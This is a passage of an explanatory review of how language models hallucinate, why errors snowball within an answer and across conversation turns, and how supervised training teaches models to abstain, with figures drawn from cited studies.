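# Training language models not to hallucinate, and the conflict with consistent output

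## What hallucination and consistency mean, and where they conflict

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, producing systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems sometimes confidently state false things, which researchers call hallucinations, and developers train models to avoid them. But training also teaches a model to write consistent text, and once it has written a false sentence, the sentences most consistent with it are often false too.

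### How a model writes, and what training changes

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in everything on the page so far, the user's question and its own unfinished answer alike, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, which Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, write out, turns the scores into probabilities:

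p(y | s) = exp f(s, y) / Σ exp f(s, y′)

Here, s is the text so far, f(s, y) is the score of token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

So the model's own words become input for its next words, on the same footing as the user's. And no step in the procedure deletes a token. (Many recent models write out hidden reasoning first and can change course there, but the visible answer still grows in one direction.)

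Earlier words can influence a model's later ones in ways that have little to do with evidence. Sun and colleagues gave OLMo-7B, a small open model, a text about a successful singer from New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits this description. When they added that the singer never watched the Lion King, the probability of "Elton John" rose, because Elton John wrote songs for that film. But he is not from New York, and the new sentence gave no reason to think he was the singer. A false statement that the model itself wrote can influence its later words in the same way.

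In pretraining, a document of t tokens yields t − 1 exercises, each with the preceding text as input and the next token as the right answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning usually repeats this exercise on requests paired with good replies, so the model learns to write what an assistant would write, including "I don't know" if the examples contain it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, with no fixed target to match. A scorer (human raters, a second model that predicts their ratings, or an automatic check) gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so what the model learns depends on which answers score well. After every stage, the model still writes one token at a time.

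### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though definitions vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and notes a rival definition that includes any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. Some taxonomies separate "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

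Their opening example is an extrinsic hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model could have abstained (declined to answer or said "I don't know") instead of guessing.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives 70% probability to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are correct, it is calibrated on those answers. Calibration is a weaker property than truthfulness. A model that gives each of ten possible birthdays for a person a 10% chance, then states one as fact, can have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still be wrong nine times in ten.

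### Missing facts and unused facts

In the birthday case, the model appears to lack the relevant fact. In other cases, it gives the wrong answer even though it can produce the relevant facts when asked for them separately.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test to tell these apart. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names without seeing either scientist's profile. Separately, it answers two probe questions about that fact, one for each candidate. The researchers tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), each with less and with more reasoning, and error rates across these eight configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of those errors,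 depending on the configuration, the model answered both probes correctly. It missed both probes in at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

These questions are designed to induce errors, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary use, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts in its test, yet fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answer directly and 11–12% when they reason first.

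It is safest to read "the model knows the fact" as shorthand for "the model gives the right answer when someone asks in another way". In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of failures, they could decode the correct first token from the model's intermediate states even though the model selected a different one. They decline to call this knowledge, since reasonable probes give different results about which facts count as available. When they made the model output the correct first token, most of the full answers were still wrong.

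This difference affects what training can achieve. A model with no information about a person's birthday can at best abstain, but one that would correctly answer a direct question about the claim it just made could, at least in principle, notice that the claim was wrong.

### Why training produces false statements and keeps them

The best-known account of the causes of hallucination comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. One part covers pretraining, and the other covers what comes after.

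The first half compares writing with a true-or-false quiz. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Make a quiz in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz: count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then reads

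err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_quiz is the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The proof covers the two ways the model can fail the quiz. If the model rates a false text above the threshold, it will generate that text with at least twice the probability that the text appears in the quiz. If it rates true texts below the threshold, calibration means it still gives all texts below the threshold about the right total probability. The few valid texts there can account for only a little of that probability (the |V|/|E| term), so the rest goes to errors.

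Spelling follows patterns, so a model passes that quiz and spells well. With birthdays, there is no pattern to learn and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so for someone absent from the training data the model can hardly beat a coin flip on the quiz. That puts err_quiz near one half and the bound near 1. A related theorem ties the hallucination rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the more items a sample contains only once, the more items it has probably missed altogether.

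All of this holds even for error-free data. It also depends on calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training loss. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, partly from computability theory, that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not, because a program that looks up answers in a table of known answers and outputs "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates.

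Such a program would be uninteresting, but it is enough to refute the strong claim. The impossibility results apply to models that must answer every possible input correctly, which a model that is allowed to abstain does not have to do.

The second half of the account asks why later training leaves so many false statements in place. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

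| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins. It also makes almost three times as many false statements.

The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score, with one point deducted for each wrong answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. This implies that wrong answers dropped from about 44% of questions to 14%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject this method. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

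The argument is weakest on causation. The survey of benchmarks shows an incentive, and the experiment shows that scoring by accuracy would penalise one fix. Neither shows that changing the benchmarks made a model hallucinate less, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The theorem about rare facts also explains ignorance much better than it explains the errors that Hu and colleagues found, where the facts were available. Finally, the framework treats any answer containing a falsehood as an error, whether it makes one false statement or builds three more on top of it, so the theory doesn't address what a model should do after the first.

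### Three meanings of consistency

Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. (It opened in 1889. The example is invented, and a current model would be unlikely to get this wrong.) Researchers might call the model "consistent" for any of these reasons:

- **Consistency with earlier text:** its next sentences agree with 1899.
- **Consistency across samples:** it says 1899 each time someone asks, in whatever words.
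- **Generator-evaluator consistency:** when someone shows it the answer and asks whether it is right, it says yes.

A model could be consistent in all three ways and still be wrong about the tower. It can also be consistent in one way but not another. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which made it inconsistent across samples, although no single answer contradicted itself. The two-answer method in the SimpleQA experiment uses this kind of disagreement. Some theoretical work uses "consistency" to mean avoiding invalid outputs, which is closer to truthfulness than to any of the three properties listed.

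From here on, "consistency" by itself means consistency with earlier text, which is the sense that can conflict with truth within a single answer.

### The conflict, and four ways to continue

If an answer already contains a false statement, the model cannot both truthfully and consistently answer a question whose true answer is incompatible with that statement. Other questions cause no conflict. For example, a model that confuses 1889 with 1899 can still truthfully and consistently say that the date falls in the nineteenth century. However, the questions that do cause a conflict are often the ones the user asked.

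For example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and which World's Fair it served as an entrance to. The model begins, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." The model can continue in four ways.

| Continuation | Next words | Truth | Coherence | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | "It was the entrance to the World's Fair of 1900." | Two false statements | Coherent | Misleads on both questions |
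| Unmarked contradiction | "It was the entrance to the World's Fair of 1889." | One false, one true | Incoherent | Right fair, but no way to tell which date to trust |
| Retraction | "That date is wrong: it opened in 1889, as the entrance to that year's fair." | False statement withdrawn, true ones in its place | Coherent | Answers both questions and marks what to discard |
| Silence | Nothing more | One false, none added | Coherent | Misleads on one question, leaves the other open |

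The unmarked contradiction and the retraction contain the same true information about the fair, but they leave the finished answer with different claims. With the unmarked contradiction, the answer claims both that the tower opened in 1899 and that visitors to a fair ten years earlier walked in underneath it. Both cannot be true, and the user has to write back to ask which is. With the retraction, the answer claims only the 1889 date. The words "opened in 1899" are still on the page, but the model has retracted them, just as a lecturer who says "sorry, 1889" has corrected herself rather than contradicted herself. Coherence depends on how the remaining claims fit together, and a retracted claim is no longer one of them.

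So after an error, truth and coherence are incompatible only until the model retracts the error. But the model has to produce the retraction as a continuation of text that asserts s, and it learned to continue text mostly from writing whose authors had probably fixed their mistakes before anyone else saw them. Supporting s can easily be the more probable continuation. Researchers call this snowballing when it produces further false statements. It is also the worst continuation for the reader, because a second claim that fits the first looks like confirmation. The false answer is rather convincing because the Paris fair of 1900 really took place.

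Retraction is the best option in this comparison only because s is false. If the model had written 1889 and then retracted it, the reader would have lost a correct answer. A model that never had the right date cannot supply it, but it can still say that it has no good basis for the date it gave. Silence is the cautious option for a model that cannot tell whether its statement is true, but it can do more harm the more the reader relies on that statement.

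## How one false statement leads to more

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "snowballing" for the "support" continuation in the Eiffel Tower example. The paper tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, which are both long out of date, but its experiment still defines the problem. Later work has tried to find out how much of the damage the first error causes, and whether the effect is stronger in larger models.

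### The original experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. Those in the second asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. In the third, each question listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether some series of flights connects two of them. The correct answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two, so a model that answered wrongly would justify its answer with something easy to check, such as a factorisation.

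For example, GPT-4 claimed that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677.

GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT got 60% wrong. When asked about their false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These are averages over the three sets of questions. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its impossible routes as false, but only 37% of its false factorisations.

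Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when two conditions hold. The first is that the model commits to an answer before explaining it. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. The second is that the question needs more computation than the model can do in one step. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation per token, and theoretical results suggest that this is too little to test large numbers for primality or to trace routes through large maps. The first word of the answer is therefore close to a guess. If the model wrongly answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime, the coherent next step is to give a factorisation, which will be false because the number is prime.

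Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question gets the model to reason before it commits to an answer. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4%, and ChatGPT's fell from 60% to 9%. Neither made any mistakes about senators. But of the 58 errors GPT-4 still made, 55 involved a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then made up the third. Reasoning first did not make the models much better at recovering from their errors. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the steps leading to it were invalid.

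The right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is "no", as it is for every question about a false factor, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on these questions without checking the division. This tendency could explain the results on primes, where GPT-4 also answered "no" to 75% of the original questions. It can't explain the results on senators and flights, where GPT-4 usually answered "yes" at first and "no" when asked again.

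### Does the first error cause the later ones?

Zhang and colleagues compared a claim in context with the same claim on its own. They didn't run the more direct test of whether the first error causes the later ones, which is to change that error and see what happens to the rest of the answer.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (*From Architecture to Output*, 2026) collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

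Inserting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as well as inserting the correct one, so this result is weaker evidence for snowballing than it looks. With the correct fact, 55% of answers had no later errors, and with the new wrong fact, 61% had none, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also generally lacked the correct facts, getting only 2 of 111 right when the researchers asked the questions afresh. Part of the improvement probably comes from the researchers picking answers in which the model had elaborated on a mistake, since almost any fresh continuation would look better. Still, the models didn't correct the mistake in any of the 111 original answers, including those from a model that reasons before answering.

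Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, ran the opposite test. They made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and then had GPT-4o write the rest. The share of true claims fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across all the text after the first sentence.

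Zhao and colleagues found more errors in longer biographies. About 94.5% of claims were true at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. They attribute this to "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses up the facts it can reproduce reliably and moves on to less reliable ones. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, the share of true claims was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts. Putting more text before a passage of fixed length made almost no difference to the passage's accuracy.

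I think that these findings fit together better than they first appear to.

The damage from an error probably depends mostly on how many later claims have to agree with it. A model that gets Ford's birthday wrong can still describe his films accurately, because they don't depend on the date. But if it wrongly says that a number is not prime, it can't support that answer without making another error.

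### Are larger models worse?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, makes a much bolder claim, that "bigger language models are less reliable" because their errors snowball faster. It covers eleven open models from three families (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3), with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all without hidden reasoning. The models wrote long answers, and a version of Claude split these into claims and checked each one, usually by searching the web.

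The headline relies on a measure called "degradation", which is the relative rise in the rate of false claims over an answer:

degradation = (rate at the end − rate at the start) / rate at the start

This measure punishes a model for starting well. If one model's rate goes from 1% to 3%, it has degraded by 200%. If another's goes from 40% to 60%, it has degraded by only 50%, even though its rate rose by ten times as many points. Converting Chakrabarti's fitted rates into percentage points gives the following (each figure rounded separately):

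| Test | Model | False at start | False at end | Relative rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ (open-domain questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 38% | 57% | 49% | 19 |
| LongFact++ | Qwen3-32B | 11% | 28% | 153% | 17 |
| FActScore (biographies) | Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 95% | 6% | 5 |
| FActScore | Qwen3-32B | 14% | 45% | 230% | 32 |
| WildHallucinations (topics from real chats) | Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 88% | 34% | 22 |
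| WildHallucinations | Qwen3-32B | 45% | 85% | 90% | 40 |

On LongFact++, the relative rise in the share of false claims triples with model size, while the rise in percentage points stays about the same. On FActScore, the larger model's share rises by more points, but the smaller model's share starts at 90% and has little room to rise. Odds avoid this ceiling. Over a FActScore answer, the odds of a false claim multiply by about 2.3 for the 1.7B model, 5.9 for the 4B model and 5.2 for the 32B model, so the effect does not increase steadily with size.

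The larger model does not end up worse than the smaller one in any of these comparisons. On LongFact++, Qwen3-32B makes fewer false claims at the end of an answer than Qwen3-1.7B makes at the start. WildHallucinations gives Chakrabarti the strongest support, since the larger model's lead shrinks from 21 points to about 3, but that test used only 48 topics. The results suggest that larger models can lose much of their lead over the course of a long answer, which is a much weaker claim than the headline claim.

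A rise over the course of an answer also needn't be snowballing, since facts exhaustion would produce one too. For more direct evidence, Chakrabarti compares claims that follow a false claim with claims that follow a true one. The ratio between the two rates of falsehood is the relative risk:

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
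| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

These figures come from "mixed" responses, which contain at least one true and one false claim. Over all responses, the relative risk for Qwen3-8B is 2.85. Chakrabarti uses mixed responses to control for topic, because an answer about someone obscure may be false from beginning to end without one false claim causing another. This controls for topic only partly, because an answer that is 10% false and one that is 80% false both count as mixed. False claims would therefore cluster to some extent even if they had no effect on each other.

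The relative risk rises with model size, but the gap in points is flat from 1.7B upwards. As with degradation, most of this rise in relative risk comes from larger models making fewer errors to begin with. The series stops at 8B, so it provides no evidence about the 32B model.

### A chain of ten claims

How much harm would a false first claim do over a whole answer? Suppose that each claim depends only on the one before it, and take the rates for Qwen3-8B in mixed responses: 0.29 after a true claim and 0.50 after a false one. If u is the probability that one claim is false, the probability for the next claim is

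0.29 × (1 − u) + 0.50 × u = 0.29 + 0.21u

Applying this repeatedly gives:

| Chance of being false | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Expected false claims among claims 2–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim false | 50.0% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 3.47 |
| First claim true | 29.0% | 35.1% | 36.4% | 3.21 |

A false first claim adds about 0.27 false claims to the next nine, and nearly all of this effect occurs by the fourth claim. With the rates from all responses (0.23 and 0.65), it adds about 0.72, but some of that increase is due to the topic.

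In a chain like this one, the correlation between neighbouring claims is 0.21, and it drops to about 0.04 between claims two apart. This fits what Zhao and colleagues measured in biographies written by GPT-4o, where the correlation was about 0.1 between neighbours and roughly zero after that.

However, the chain can't explain why the error rate keeps rising. The rate it predicts levels off at about 37% by the fourth or fifth claim, while Chakrabarti finds a roughly linear rise through the whole answer. Either some errors have effects that last much longer than one claim, or something besides snowballing, such as facts exhaustion, causes much of the rise. The chain also averages over very different kinds of errors. If a model confuses a person with a namesake in its first sentence, it may get almost everything after that wrong, but this would barely change an average over thousands of pairs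 of claims.

### Bias, risk and the intervention

Chakrabarti also proposes a mechanism. It starts from the disagreement between the model and a stronger one, which the paper calls an oracle:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here, x is a possible next token, p_M(x) is the probability the model gives it, and p_O(x) is the probability the oracle gives it after the same text. A positive δ means that the model gives the token a higher probability than the oracle does. The oracle is usually a larger model from the same family, such as Qwen3-32B, so it can also be wrong.

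The average squared disagreement, over tokens drawn from the model, splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

E stands for that average. KL(p_M ‖ p_O), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of δ itself, and Chakrabarti calls its square "bias". Var[δ], the variance of δ, measures how much the disagreement differs from token to token, and Chakrabarti calls it "risk".

Suppose the model is about to write the year the Eiffel Tower opened and gives 1889 and 1899 a 50% chance each (treating each year as one token). The oracle gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for 1889 and 1.61 for 1899. The average is 0.51, so the bias is 0.26, while the risk is 1.21. Most of the disagreement is risk because the model could sample either the correct date or a false one that every later token has to follow.

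A model can compute its entropy, a measure of how unsure it is about the next token, from its own probabilities, but it can't compute the risk, which depends on the oracle. Both jump when a false claim begins. In the Qwen3 models, entropy then loses half of that increase within one token, while the risk (measured as a standard deviation) takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do so. So for a few tokens the model looks confident again while still disagreeing with the oracle. Entropy and risk are still related, because a model that puts all its probability on one token has zero entropy and, under this definition, zero risk, even if the token is wrong.

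Chakrabarti reports that risk rises from 31% of the squared disagreement at 1.7B parameters to 49% at 14B. This is again a relative measure. Both risk and bias shrink as models get larger, but bias shrinks faster.

To test whether risk causes false claims, Chakrabarti reduced it while the models were writing. Wherever the oracle strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, the program replaced the model's probabilities with

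q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average disagreement, λ controls how heavily to penalise tokens far from that average, and ν keeps the average where it was. This lowers the risk and leaves the bias alone. Across six models, it removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%, and the answers stayed about as long, with nearly as many claims. Raising the risk instead didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that disturbing the text isn't enough by itself.

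The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model. The method also needs the stronger model running at every step, so Chakrabarti describes the result as a ceiling rather than a usable technique. Anyone who can run Qwen3-32B alongside Qwen3-8B could let the larger model write the answer instead.

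A narrower version of the test is less convincing. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive false claims and reduced the risk only between them, which prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. But the sample included only pairs whose second claim was false, so some of those claims would be true on a new attempt even without the method. For Qwen3-8B, the method prevented 33–39% of them, and in mixed responses half of the claims after a false one are true anyway.

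Semantic entropy detects likely hallucinations by sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how much they disagree in meaning. Higher disagreement gives a higher score, and a high score flags a likely hallucination. Chakrabarti sampled 25 answers per question and found that scores were 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that started a run of false claims. There were also more follow-on claims, 10,900 against 2,858.

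One possible reason is that follow-on claims are often details of a story that doesn't appear in the other 24 answers. Those answers neither support nor contradict the claims, and the method counts this as agreement. Whatever the reason, using disagreement between samples to decide which claims a model should leave out may catch the first error and miss the ones that depend on it.

### Errors carried across conversation turns

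A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so errors can also spread from one turn of a conversation to the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Then they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong.

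The more errors the researchers put in, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so an old error carrying over did not count as a new one. They call the effect self-conditioning. Larger models lasted for more turns but still showed the effect, while letting the models reason before each answer removed it. The difficulty of each step seems to matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed accurate when models only had to add one per turn.

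Models repeat false factual answers as well as errors in running totals. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the conversation and tested seven open models. When the models then chose wrongly, they repeated a mistake from the conversation more than 75% of the time. Some of these matches would happen by chance. Each question has only three wrong options, so a third of wrong choices would match a single planted mistake, and more would match if several were planted. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one.

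A model's design can affect how readily it repeats a falsehood. Sadi and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba models, which process earlier text differently. Both kinds were trained on the same data. The researchers planted false statements in a text, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The largest transformer repeated them in 650 of 666 cases, and the largest Mamba model in 566. The prompts asked for answers based only on the text, so the models were partly following instructions.

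Other studies look at conversations in which models made their own mistakes:

- *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70–90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's previous responses.
- *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a set of reasoning puzzles played over several rounds, reports that after a first error the model's next conclusion is wrong 65–70% of the time, and that this approaches 100% by the fifth round.
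- *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave models a task in pieces. Conversations in which the model tried to answer within the first 20% of turns scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 when it waited for the last 20%.
- Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models for cited answers on law, medicine, research and coding, and found more hallucinations in later turns, which they put down to earlier errors spreading.

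Snowballing would produce all of these patterns, but hard problems would produce some of them too. A puzzle that a model fails in the first round is more likely to be one it can't solve at all, and later questions in a conversation may be more specialised.

Removing the model's earlier replies is a better test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) did this with maths problems that a user reveals bit by bit, and found that models do worse when their past replies stay in the conversation. In some cases, a detail the model invented early on persisted for several turns and led to a wrong final answer. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes from work like this that models may rely too heavily on their own earlier mistakes, and looks for ways to find and repair the turn where a conversation went wrong.

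A program can delete or edit an old reply before the next turn begins, but within an answer the model has to correct itself in words because the user has already read the mistake. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do this only occasionally, and suggested fine-tuning models on wrong answers followed by an explicit correction.

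## Supervised training to say "I don't know"

The surest way to stop one false statement from leading to more is to prevent the first one. Supervised fine-tuning can do this by pairing questions a model can't answer with replies like "I don't know". Choosing those questions is the hard part. If they are chosen poorly, the model may still invent facts, or refuse to give facts it could have produced.

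### The procedure

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, set out a version with five steps:

1. Ask the model each question several times. They sampled ten answers per question, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Grade each answer against a reference answer. The share that is right is the model's "expected accuracy" on that question.
3. Set a threshold, τ. If the expected accuracy is at least τ, the question counts as known.
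4. Write the target answer. For a known question this is one of the model's own correct answers, with or without a hedge in front. For an unknown one it is a stock apology and an abstention.
5. Mix the two kinds of question and fine-tune. They used 8,000 trivia questions, from a pool in which the model's usual answer was right half the time, so that it would learn to refuse neither too often nor too rarely.

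The threshold matters a lot. Here are five questions with invented scores:

| Question | Right answers out of 10 | Label at τ = 0.1 | Label at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | Known | Known |
| When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 7 | Known | Known |
| Who was the tower's architect? | 4 | Known | Unknown |
| How many rivets does it have? | 1 | Known | Unknown |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

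At the lower threshold, the model learns to answer the question about rivets, which it gets wrong nine times out of ten, and at the higher one it learns to abstain on the question about the architect, which it gets right four times out of ten. As a compromise, the target could be a hedged answer, such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but it was Stephen Sauvestre."

The right threshold τ depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p > c/(1 + c). So τ = 0.5 makes sense if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and τ = 0.1 makes sense only if it does a ninth as much. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 in their main experiments. When they raised it, the model abstained more often, both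 when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

Labels based on ten samples are also noisy. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly will give at least one correct answer in ten samples about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and one correct answer is enough to meet the threshold when τ = 0.1.

Another version drops the threshold and trains on all ten samples, replacing each wrong answer with an abstention. The architect question would yield four examples with his name and six with an apology. This teaches the model roughly how often it is right, but it doesn't really remove the threshold. If a program always picks the most probable next token, the model will still tend to abstain whenever the apology is the most likely opening.

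Yang and colleagues tried these versions on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested it on other questions from the same trivia dataset. "Useful abstention" in the table is the share of questions the model declined, out of those it did not answer correctly either before or after training. "Over-abstention" is the share of questions it declined after training, out of those it answered correctly before.

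| Method | Useful abstention | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Permission to abstain in the prompt, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Training with τ = 0.1 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with hedges in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Training on all ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Training clearly works better than asking the model to be honest, though even the most cautious version gave a wrong answer to about a third of the questions it should have declined. The differences were larger on 1,000 questions about who wrote papers from 2023, which were too recent for the model to know. The plain threshold version abstained on only 34% of them and made up authors for the rest. The version with hedges abstained on 80%, and the one trained on all ten samples abstained on 86%. Labels that carry some information about confidence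 seem to teach the model something more general than yes-or-no labels do.

### R-Tuning and knowledge probing

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had published a simpler method a month earlier, in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each question once and compared its answer with the reference. In the main version, the training text always contains the reference answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure. The text ends with "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

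When someone uses the trained model, a program adds the same question after each answer. The model therefore still writes the false answer, and expresses doubt only in reply to that question. This is useful to a developer who can hide answers marked "unsure", but it isn't abstention in the ordinary sense.

A second version does teach abstention, by replacing the reference answer with a phrase like "It is not known" wherever the model had been wrong. On one set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 44% of them and got 86% of those right, so it was right on about 38% of the whole set and wrong on about 6%. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning answered every question and was right on 64% and wrong on 36%. Whether the abstaining model is an improvement depends on c.

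A third version needs no reference answers to sort the questions. It samples ten answers to each, then measures how much they vary using entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here, p(a) is the share of the ten samples that give answer a. If all ten agree, u is zero. The half of the questions with the highest u gets the "unsure" label. Sorting by u did about as well as sorting by correctness, and often better, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. A model that dates the Eiffel Tower to 1899 in all ten samples would learn to say that it is sure.

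Meta used a related method, knowledge probing, for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The questions come from the pretraining text instead of a quiz. The model writes a question about a passage and answers it several times without seeing the passage, and a grader compares the answers with the passage. If the model keeps answering a question wrong, the training data pairs that question with a refusal. This lets a developer produce questions in bulk about text the model has seen.

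These methods are old for the field but remain in use. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose R-Tuning because it was still widely used, along with an extension for models that read retrieved documents. In the extension, the training target depends on whether the model can answer using those documents. The main complaint about supervised abstention is that it often fails to generalise to new kinds of question, as *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reported. Newer methods reward abstention through reinforcement learning, or train the model to check a draft answer before committing to it.

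### Why true facts can teach a model to invent

Fine-tuning a model on true statements can make it hallucinate more if it hasn't already learned those facts.

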